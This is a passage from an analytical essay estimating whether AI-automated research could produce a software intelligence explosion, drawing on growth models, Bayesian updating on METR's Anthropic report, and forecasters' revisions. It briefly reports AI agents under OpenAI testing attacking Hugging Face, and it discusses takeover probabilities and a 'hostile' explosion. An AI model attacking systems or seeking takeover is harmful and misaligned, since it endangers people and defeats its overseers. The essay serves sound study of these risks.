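L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. At σ = 0, extra work on one task doesn't make up for less on another at all. If people must then do a tenth of the tasks, research output can reach at most ten times what they would produce alone, because they can all move to those tasks. At Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, the limit is about 370 times.

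The limit rises as the human share of tasks shrinks, so Tadepalli can define returns to research for capability as well as efficiency. The returns for capability are the number of times this limit doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The smaller of the two returns eventually determines growth, and a software intelligence explosion occurs if that smaller value exceeds 1. AI doesn't have to automate research completely, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

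### From six inputs to 49% of draws

Tadepalli estimates both returns from six inputs. The growth rates in the table compound continuously, so an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 means efficiency grows by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Falling computing power needed for a fixed test score |
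| Growth of research labour | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Staff numbers at AI companies since late 2022 |
| Growth of the 50% time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's estimate of a doubling every 131 days since 2023 |
| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | A study separating better algorithms from added training compute |
| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Times that people took on METR's tasks |
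| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Economic models of automation |

For efficiency, the calculation is one division. When progress is steady while the research workforce grows, the added researchers are just making up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research labour then equals the returns to research:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

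Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain growth.

Capability takes more steps because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, or knows which of them AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. He then estimates how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. With k = 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the hours that still require people. Only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from software counts, because training compute would stay fixed. The returns are then

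(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = 3.45

when he uses the unrounded inputs.

Both results exceed 1, but the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of them from the ranges in the table. The middle 95% of draws put the returns between 0.45 and 2.52 for efficiency, and between 0.60 and 8.22 for capability. The efficiency returns exceeded 1, the threshold for an explosion, in 56% of draws, and the capability returns did in 85%. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, only capability in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%.

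Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws, so it is the likely bottleneck in this model. Knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether a draw explodes, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. The share of draws that exploded rose from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

### Why 49% is not the probability of an explosion

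Tadepalli chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges could considerably change the share of draws that explode. He warns that this share "is not the probability" of a software intelligence explosion.

The efficiency figure depends heavily on such choices. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate of 1.17 for the fall in computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance on science questions. He divides the other half equally among estimates of 0.99 for training language models, 0.92 for training image-recognition systems, and 0.09 for gains in language-model training that don't depend on its scale. The last estimate comes from a study that retrained old designs with and without later innovations. It attributed most of the efficiency gained from 2012 to 2023 to changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

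Used alone, the highest of the four estimates gives returns of 1.36, and the lowest gives 0.10. If Tadepalli had left out the lowest, his central value would have been 1.26 instead of 1.07, and efficiency would have exceeded 1 in roughly 70% of draws instead of 56%. The 56% figure therefore depends heavily on whether this one estimate measures the right thing, even though he gives it only a sixth of the weight, and the figure's closeness to half is not evidence that the true chance is close to half.

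The capability figure has a similar weakness. Tadepalli estimated k from 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Only 15 took over four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Fitting the same curve to only the tasks that took over one hour lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52, which would reduce the returns for capability from 3.45 to about 1.4. Much AI research takes weeks or months, so the model depends on the pattern among short tasks continuing far beyond the data.

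The data are also all historical and come from different periods. Staff growth covers the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. Dividing one by the other assumes that neither rate depends much on the period. The model also assumes constant elasticities, so doubling research yields the same proportional gain in efficiency however advanced the software already is. That assumption matters a great deal because the model defines an explosion by what happens to growth as the technology level rises without limit. For the same reason, the 49% is not tied to any date and includes very slow accelerations as well as fast ones.

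Tadepalli's model also counts only the chips that run AI researchers, leaving out those that companies need to train new models and run experiments. He calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and including it would make an explosion harder to achieve. The model treats an AI with far better judgment than any person about which experiments to run as only a more efficient researcher, so it leaves out explosions driven by superhuman research judgment. Including those would make an explosion easier to achieve. Nobody knows how far these two omissions cancel out.

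### Other estimates of the returns to research

Several groups have estimated r, usually with a single measure of software progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, asks what would happen once AI systems could do all of AI research. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) followed it with *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used the history of computer chess. Tadepalli compares their results with his own figure for efficiency:

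| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models and image recognition | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

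Most of the central values are above 1, and most of the ranges include 1. The six results are not independent, because the studies share data and methods. They all still indicate that r is probably not close to zero, under the studies' definitions of research input and output.

Some of the disagreement is over how fast efficiency is improving. Eth and Davidson considered estimates that the efficiency of training language models doubles every eight months and that the cost of running them halves about every four months. They thought eight months was too conservative because it left out improvements made after the main training run, and four months too aggressive because it included cheaper hardware and market forces, so they settled on about six months. Tadepalli's 0.92 corresponds to a doubling time of about nine months. Dividing the six-month rate by his figure for staff growth would give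 r of about 1.6.

Estimates of r also depend on what counts as research input, so the same efficiency record is compatible with either a fizzle or an explosion. Ho and Whitfill considered counting computing power for experiments as an input alongside staff. Because spending on computing power has grown faster than staff, total input then grows at about 1.15 a year, the top of Tadepalli's range. Dividing his efficiency rate by 1.15 gives an r of 0.80, which implies a fizzle. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector would instead put r above 4, because their numbers have grown by only about 23% a year.

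The models also make different assumptions about automation. Eth and Davidson start from full automation, as do Davidson and Houlden, so no task has to wait for a person. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both automation and efficiency to advance fast enough. New capabilities can't make up for slow efficiency gains in that model, as they can in one with a single measure of progress. Eth and Davidson think capability gains may have been the larger part of recent software progress, in which case their efficiency data would underestimate that progress.

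*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) also separates capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, it focuses on directly measuring how one quantity responds to another, rather than deriving the responses from a model of research tasks. This approach needs fewer assumptions but can make less use of historical data. Ho and Whitfill's call for experiments points to a similar difficulty. Historical records show efficiency rising while staff, chips and AI assistance also rose, so it is hard to tell from them what would happen if only AI labour grew.

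### Naam's case for a weaker loop

Naam (September 2026) gives a much lower estimate than any in the table. He thinks the feedback loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself", let alone to run away. If he measures strength on the same scale as r, this implies an r between 0.1 and 0.2. He calls the calibration tentative and still expects AI to improve rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology.

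The main disagreement is about how much additional AI researchers contribute. Naam points out in a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. He finds an even stronger assumption in Chan and colleagues' paper, where doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. He contrasts these figures with experiments in which groups of AI agents work together on hard problems. Adding agents often makes the group faster, but the gains in what it can solve diminish very quickly.

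According to Naam, the gains from larger teams were logarithmic or weaker in the clearest experiments. With logarithmic returns, going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100. In Jones's equation, this means replacing R^λ with the logarithm of R. A logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power, so even a small β would eventually outweigh it and the growth rate would fall. No improvement in efficiency could then sustain an explosion, because extra AI labour would add so little.

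Another of Naam's comparisons comes from OpenAI, where tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship followed a power law, doubling the tokens would produce about 7% more experiments. But experiments need chips as well as AI labour. An agent might also use tokens to improve an experiment, which would not raise the count.

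The experiments with groups of agents are more relevant, but AI research isn't one hard problem. A company can give separate teams separate problems, and Naam accepts that output can rise in proportion to input when jobs are independent. His estimate is more convincing if progress depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs, which he thinks a self-sustaining loop would require, than if it comes from many small improvements. OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which used around 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours, doesn't settle the matter because there is no comparison with a smaller team.

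*Lossy Self-Improvement* also predicts that repetition and friction will grow as companies put more agents on a problem, which means a low λ in Jones's equation. It adds the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that further progress gets harder as people understand intelligence better. β would then rise over time, whereas most of the models keep it constant.

### Thorstad's objections and the modellers' replies

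Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis are far too ambitious. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

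The growth models already include this effect as β, as Thorstad acknowledges, so the disagreement is over its size. One of his examples shows why falling research productivity doesn't rule out acceleration. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed about 18 times the effort to keep doubling the capacity of its chips every two years. Capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so the returns were about five doublings of capacity per doubling of effort. If better chips had supplied all of the research effort, progress could have accelerated despite the fall in productivity, but the industry also needed human engineers and expensive factories.

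Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. He notes that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's components become faster and the rest do not, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli's limit gives the same factor of ten when σ is 0 and people must do a tenth of the tasks. Tadepalli replies that AI would take over the remaining tasks quickly enough for the returns for capability to be about 1.35, even with σ at 0 and the other inputs at their baselines.

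This reply covers bottlenecks in labour, but not in computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing power. When the input is all research compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means that more labour can readily make up for a shortage of chips. The estimate falls to about zero when only experiments at the scale of the largest models are considered, which means that more labour cannot make up for the shortage. Computing power is therefore less likely to prevent an explosion if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

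Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms can often overcome limits on computing power and training time, or at least ease them. Algorithmic improvements have historically let researchers do the same experiment or training run with less computing power. If this continues, a fixed stock of chips can support more experiments, and each training run can take less time. They conclude that bottlenecks would slow progress but might not prevent an explosion.

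Ord shows that growth towards a mathematical singularity is possible only if what he calls the generation time, the time needed to get from one AI system to its successor, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it cannot fall below three months, and each generation is ten times as efficient as the last, efficiency rises 10,000-fold in a year. This is extraordinarily fast, but it is exponential growth with no further acceleration. A minimum training time would therefore end the acceleration, although a great deal could happen before then.

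Thorstad's strongest argument is that evidence about growth describes only the period in which it was measured. Chalmers compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person to argue that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines. Thorstad replies that this comparison covers one moment, very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A model from 1960 fitted past population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed. Estimates of r likewise describe only the range of software progress that researchers have already made, and r could be above 1 in that range and below 1 later.

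The modellers mostly accept this. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes Davidson's earlier model as one in which returns are expected to worsen before growth becomes infinite, so the singularity fizzles out. Ord answers that a model of explosive growth needs to fit only a limited stretch of progress. If r stays above 1 long enough for efficiency to rise a thousandfold, AI may become much more powerful even if growth then levels off. This answers Thorstad only in part, because the event he disputes is much larger.

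He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. How much this shows depends on the scale, because each additional 400 points in chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. The objection does expose a gap in the evidence, since nobody has shown how much better at research an AI system becomes when its software is ten times as efficient.

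Thorstad argues that all this places the burden of proof on those who predict a singularity. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, published a similar argument using a simple model. In it, the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. Ord considers an equation in which the rate is proportional to intelligence multiplied by its logarithm, which makes growth faster than any exponential. The two equations differ by a single factor, and the data cover too narrow a range to choose between such forms with confidence.

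The estimates of r do not meet the standard of proof that Thorstad sets for claims about machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But they do show that diminishing returns alone don't make self-sustaining acceleration implausible, because some measured returns are above the threshold and others are below it.

### Temporary speed-ups when r is below 1

The threshold at r = 1 determines only whether progress keeps accelerating. In Jones's equation, the growth rate at any moment also depends on research effort, R. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers today. This increase in research effort would immediately make progress much faster, whatever the value of r.

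Suppose efficiency is doubling every six months when automation arrives, automation multiplies research effort tenfold, there is no duplication, and r = 0.8. Progress immediately becomes ten times as fast, then starts to slow. Efficiency still rises about 400-fold in the first year, which would have taken more than four years at the old pace. The growth rate returns to its old level only after about two and a half years, when efficiency has risen 10,000-fold.

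Such a speed-up could be as disruptive as some explosions, which can start slowly. With r = 1.07 but no initial jump in research effort, for example, progress would take five and a half years to double in speed. The returns still matter after a jump, however. In the first six months after a tenfold jump, efficiency would rise about 56-fold with r = 0.8 and about 10,000-fold with r = 1.07. These figures assume that r stays constant and that nothing else holds research back, which becomes less plausible as the gains get larger.

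Automation can also be gradual. While AI is taking over more tasks, effective research effort keeps rising, and progress may accelerate for years even if r is below 1. Growth in outside inputs, such as spending on chips, can have the same effect. The acceleration from automation ends when few tasks are left or the remaining ones are hard to automate.

A doubling in the speed of progress, such as the one METR estimated at Anthropic, could therefore occur whether r is above or below 1. To tell a temporary speed-up from a self-sustaining one, researchers would have to compare growth in efficiency with growth in all research inputs, including AI labour and experimental compute. If efficiency kept growing faster than those inputs combined, r would be above 1 over that period. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten, and most come from older or openly available models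 rather than the newest systems inside the companies.

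## How far the evidence should move a probability

The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic is evidence for self-sustaining progress only if the doubling was more likely with such progress than without. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update.

### A worked update

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts with a 10% credence that AI progress has become self-sustaining, then observes a twofold acceleration. The reader thinks this acceleration had a probability of 0.6 if progress is self-sustaining and 0.3 if it is not, because a new training method or a temporary speed-up could also have caused it. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

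Someone else could accept METR's measurement in full and still arrive at a different answer:

| Probability of the doubling if progress is self-sustaining | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Credence after starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 2 | 18% |

The measurement is the same in every row. Most of the variation comes from the second column, which shows how often progress would double in speed without a self-sustaining loop. Nobody has a set of past cases to count, so people can only estimate this from earlier accelerations, such as the one that came with reasoning models, and from growth models in which r is below 1. In the last row, the doubling was very unlikely under both hypotheses, yet the update is no larger than with 0.6 and 0.3.

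The observation is METR's estimate that a doubling happened, which may be wrong. Suppose METR would report a doubling with probability 0.9 if it had happened and 0.2 if it had not. The probability of that report is then 0.62 if progress is self-sustaining and 0.41 if it isn't. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5, and the credence rises only to 14%.

If the reader's estimates of the later steps stay the same, an update like this changes the risk of a hostile intelligence explosion proportionally. Raising this probability from 10% to 18% would multiply that risk by about 1.8.

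### Observations that would discriminate better

If progress at a company kept accelerating while its computing power and staff stayed flat, most of the rival explanations would fail. A reader might give this observation a probability of 0.5 if progress is self-sustaining and 0.05 if it is not. The ratio of 10 would raise a 10% credence in self-sustaining progress to 53%. The second probability is above zero because gradual automation can speed up research for a while even if r is below 1, so a longer flat period would be better evidence. AI companies have little reason to run this experiment, but a hiring freeze or a chip shortage would come close to it.

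How long the fast growth lasts also helps to separate the hypotheses. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because it attributes the faster growth to scaling up reinforcement learning, in which models train by trial and error on scored tasks. A self-sustaining loop gives no reason to expect a slowdown then. Fast growth through the end of 2027 would therefore count against the reinforcement learning explanation, and a slowdown would count in its favour.

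The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez uses duration in a similar way in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). She says that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's acceleration, but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument works well against any single event, but less well against hiring and data collection that continued throughout the year.

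Likelihoods are also more credible when people state them before the result arrives, because afterwards anyone can choose a pair that gives the answer they want. Anthropic had predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. In response, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction more precise, gave it a chance of about 6%, and described how progress up to 2027 would have to look for it to be likely. Readers can check each new measurement against that description. The post also criticised Anthropic for not making intermediate predictions.

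### Redactions, selection and interests

Outsiders see only what a company discloses, so the relevant likelihoods are the probabilities of that disclosure when progress is fast and when it is slow. If a company would announce rapid progress in either case, its announcement is not evidence of fast progress. If a company would make the announcement in 90% of cases when progress is fast and in 60% when it is slow, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

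Choosing which measurement to report after seeing the results also weakens the evidence. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent indicators, and each has a 5% chance of showing a doubling by accident. The chance of at least one accidental doubling is 64%, so an impressive chart that the company picked afterwards is weak evidence. The problem disappears if the company names the indicator beforehand or publishes all 20.

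Poor measurement can also bring the ratio close to 1, even without selection. For example, the staff survey in Anthropic's February report had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR (2026) pointed to earlier research showing that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

AI developers can have an interest in overstating their speed or in understating it. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls scenarios of imminent superhuman AI "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need to raise enormous sums. That is a reason to discount a company's own claims of rapid progress. But Anthropic also has a reason to understate its speed. Rodriguez explains that the company has set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and plans to have taken specific security and monitoring steps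 by the time it reaches that threshold.

An admission against a company's interest is stronger evidence than a boast, because the company would rarely make it if it were false. Suppose a company would admit to crossing a threshold it had set for itself in half the cases where it had crossed it, and in one in 20 cases where it had not. An admission would then multiply the odds that it had crossed the threshold by 10.

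The redactions in METR's November report weaken the evidence in a different way. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, so Anthropic could not have biased them by suppressing an unwelcome one. Anthropic's commercial reason for secrecy applies equally to details that suggest a bottleneck and details that suggest faster progress, so readers can infer little from the redactions about which way the hidden evidence points.

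Readers cannot check the hidden evidence themselves. METR acknowledges, in a statement that uncutnews.ch reprints in German, that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. This limits how far METR's conclusion should move a reader's probability. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that METR would have reached the same conclusion if it were false, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, however strong the hidden evidence is.

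thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the one it could publish. Even if so, METR had already used the hidden evidence when it reached its conclusions. A reader who has updated on those conclusions would count the evidence twice by adding something extra for what lies behind the redactions.

Material that METR never saw is a more serious problem, because no one outside Anthropic has taken it into account. According to thezvi, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it considered the information too sensitive, and the staff interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

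A document without redactions may be no more open than a redacted one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to comment on, but the Anthropic report it reviewed relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR was able to ask the company more than two dozen questions, an opportunity ordinary readers did not have.

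Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says he uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released records of everyday work as detailed as OpenAI's. Unless Anthropic would have published impressive records, a reader can't infer from their absence that the records are unimpressive. Its commercial reasons for secrecy apply to impressive records too.

### Sixty years without an explosion

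If new measurements can raise the probability of an explosion, a long period without one should be able to lower it. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the management scholar El Louadi (2025) argues that there have been "exactly zero instances" of the phenomenon Good described in the 60 years since his paper, and that this absence "demands a Bayesian update" towards scepticism about near-term catastrophe.

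The size of the update should depend on the hazard, the chance of an explosion in a given year if none has happened yet. Suppose first that the hazard has been constant since 1965. At 10% a year, the probability of 60 years without an explosion is 0.9 to the power of 60, or about 0.2%. At 1% a year, it is 55%. The absence of an explosion therefore favours the lower hazard by about 300 to 1, so El Louadi's argument is strong if the hazard has been constant.

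The absence of a hostile intelligence explosion so far does not make the probability of one negligible. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace starts by treating every yearly probability between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After 60 years without one, the rule gives a 1 in 62 chance for the next year and about a 14% chance over the next ten.

But Good's argument doesn't imply a constant hazard. He argued that an explosion would follow once machines could design better machines, which the computers of 1975 and 1995 could not do. Suppose instead that the hazard is zero until AI can do a substantial part of AI research and 10% a year from then on. If AI reached that point in 2025, a reader in late 2026 has about one year of relevant evidence. A year without an explosion has a probability of 0.9 on this hypothesis and 1 if explosions are impossible, so a credence of 50% falls only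 to 47%. With a constant hazard of 10% a year since 1965, it would have fallen to about 0.2%.

El Louadi's other evidence supports the delayed hazard. He says that people originated every major breakthrough in AI architecture from 2023 to 2025, and that no leading model had proposed, validated and deployed a new architecture. If so, AI was not yet doing the research that an explosion requires, and the quiet years before 2025 are almost no evidence of what will happen when it does. They are better evidence of when AI would reach that stage, since Good and others expected it much earlier.

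The experiments he cites are more relevant than the time that has passed. He reports that attempts to build self-improving systems produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. Someone who believes that r is below 1 would predict this, but so would someone who expects an explosion only from much more capable systems. The likelihood ratio is therefore probably modest.

Two of El Louadi's charts do not help determine whether AI has been speeding up research. One shows steady progress in training from 2012 to 2025 with no upward bend. He explains that he drew the line by converting growth in training compute into performance with a fixed formula, so it would have stayed straight even if AI had been speeding up research. The other chart shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending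 rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. MMLU scores cannot go above 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached the maximum.

The second chart is based on a reasonable prediction. El Louadi argues that if AI were automating its own improvement, each new improvement should need less human effort and computing power. Researchers could test this on a measure with no maximum score, and the result would distinguish between the competing hypotheses better than another uneventful year would.

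Years without an intelligence explosion will be stronger evidence against one if AI is doing most of the research. If a hypothesis implies a 10% chance of an explosion each year from that point, five years without one would lower a 50% credence in the hypothesis to 37%, and 20 years would lower it to 11%.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years. The group publishes its forecasts, the reasons for them and any changes it makes, which provides an unusually clear record of how people respond to this evidence.

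Its forecasts refer to several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A Superhuman AI Researcher can take over AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

| Date | Change | Main reasons |
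|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | New model, with smaller gains from AI before coding is fully automated |
| 2 April 2026 | Median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) | Faster growth in time horizons, more useful coding agents |
| 16 August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up work |
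| November 2026 | Median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027 (Lifland) | METR's study of Anthropic |

The December change came mostly from rethinking. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes a significant part of it to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Ten months later, METR measured this speedup at Anthropic and found it to be high.

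New data mattered more in April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier after METR revised its tasks and newer models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated that time horizons were doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to four months and Lifland to four and a half.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this change alone would bring the Automated Coder's arrival forward by about six months. The change may double-count evidence, since the model's measured time horizon was already in the data. It is justified to the extent that Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon suggested.

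By August, the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. Its forecasts changed more in November. According to thezvi, who quotes the group's post, all its forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They say METR's report was the biggest source of the change and that, if METR is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

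Kokotajlo had given a probability of roughly 4% to an acceleration like the one that occurred. A surprise this large can justify a large update, but it doesn't have to. By Bayes' rule, an observation can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most 1 divided by the observation's overall probability, which is about 25 here. The actual factor depends on how probable the observation was if the hypothesis is true, compared with that overall 4%. Suppose a forecaster gives self-sustaining progress a 10% chance. If the acceleration had a 12% probability with self-sustaining progress and about 3% without it, the forecaster should now raise that 10% to about 30%. If the acceleration was equally improbable either way, the estimate should stay at 10%, and the surprise mainly suggests that the forecaster was too sure of the old trend.

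People who had expected the result should move less. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's figure did not surprise thezvi, who updated only slightly and argued that others were making up for failing to update earlier. Both reactions can be rational, because the same report is more informative to someone who expected something else.

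### Christiano, Cotra and the sceptics

thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. She based this judgment about the present rate of progress on METR's report and the policy's wording. A reader who has already taken the report into account learns how one well-informed person interprets the threshold, but doesn't get a second measurement of Anthropic's speed.

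Paul Christiano helped invent a method that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, summarised Christiano's view as a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

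This number concerns what AI systems would be able to do. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano separately estimates what they would do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That estimate has no one-year limit, and he hopes people will do better.

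The AI Futures Project, Cotra and Christiano all changed or stated their views within weeks of METR's report, and the project's forecasters and Cotra cite it directly. Treating each statement as separate evidence would therefore count much of METR's evidence several times. Christiano's lectures also draw on other material, including the July attack on the company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, but most of that material is relevant to hostility rather than to the speed of research.

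Naam objects that the *AI 2027* scenario and the group's recent updates build on METR's time horizons, and he wants forecasters to update on records of everyday work at OpenAI and Google too. He says that influential forecasts imply AI systems in 2027 will be able to do tasks that would take a person years. If company records that year still show agents failing at most tasks that take a few days, those forecasts will have done badly.

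In April, the AI Futures Project (2026) counted the fast growth of Anthropic's revenue among the signs that progress was on track. In their interview, Patel and Christiano discuss why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. If fast growth counted in favour of short timelines, slow growth must count against them, though perhaps only a little, since revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips.

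Ege Erdil, whose study of computer chess estimated r to be below 1, remains more sceptical than Kokotajlo. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 50% is 1 to 1, so a single observation with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise Erdil's probability to 50%.

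Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AIs that can win any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Suppose, for illustration, that one forecaster gives the explosion a 40% chance in 2027 and 15% in 2028, and another gives it 5% and 15%. Their totals for the two years are 55% and 20%. If 2027 passes without an explosion, the first should fall to 25% and the second to about 16%, which would shrink the gap between them from 35 percentage points to about 9.

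### Are the revisions coherent?

When the group lengthened its timelines in late 2025, Marcus took this as proof that the scenario had never had a sound basis. When the group shortened them a year later, thezvi complained that the change was overdue. A good forecaster may revise in either direction, but should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision.

The rule follows from Bayes' rule. In the worked example, the reader thought a twofold acceleration had an overall probability of 0.33, and would go from 10% to 18% on seeing one. Without it, the reader would have to fall to 6%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible results average exactly 10%:

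0.33 × 18.2% + 0.67 × 6.0% = 10%

A person who expects next year's evidence to raise their probability on average should raise it today. Anyone who would treat an acceleration as strong evidence for an explosion must also treat the absence of an acceleration as evidence against an explosion.

It is hard to tell from a single sequence of forecasts whether someone obeys this rule. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that uses the size of the changes as well as their direction. If p is the forecaster's probability for an event, each revision adds the square of the change in p to the total movement. The remaining uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, total movement equals, on average, the total reduction in uncertainty.

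Suppose someone goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again. Each change adds 0.3 squared, or 0.09, to the movement, for a total of 0.27, while uncertainty rises from 0.21 to 0.24. A coherent forecaster who starts at 30% moves 0.21 on average by the time the answer is known. A forecaster whose record looks like this over many questions is probably overreacting to news, while too little movement suggests underreacting. One question isn't enough to tell, because a coherent forecaster can also meet a run of misleading evidence.

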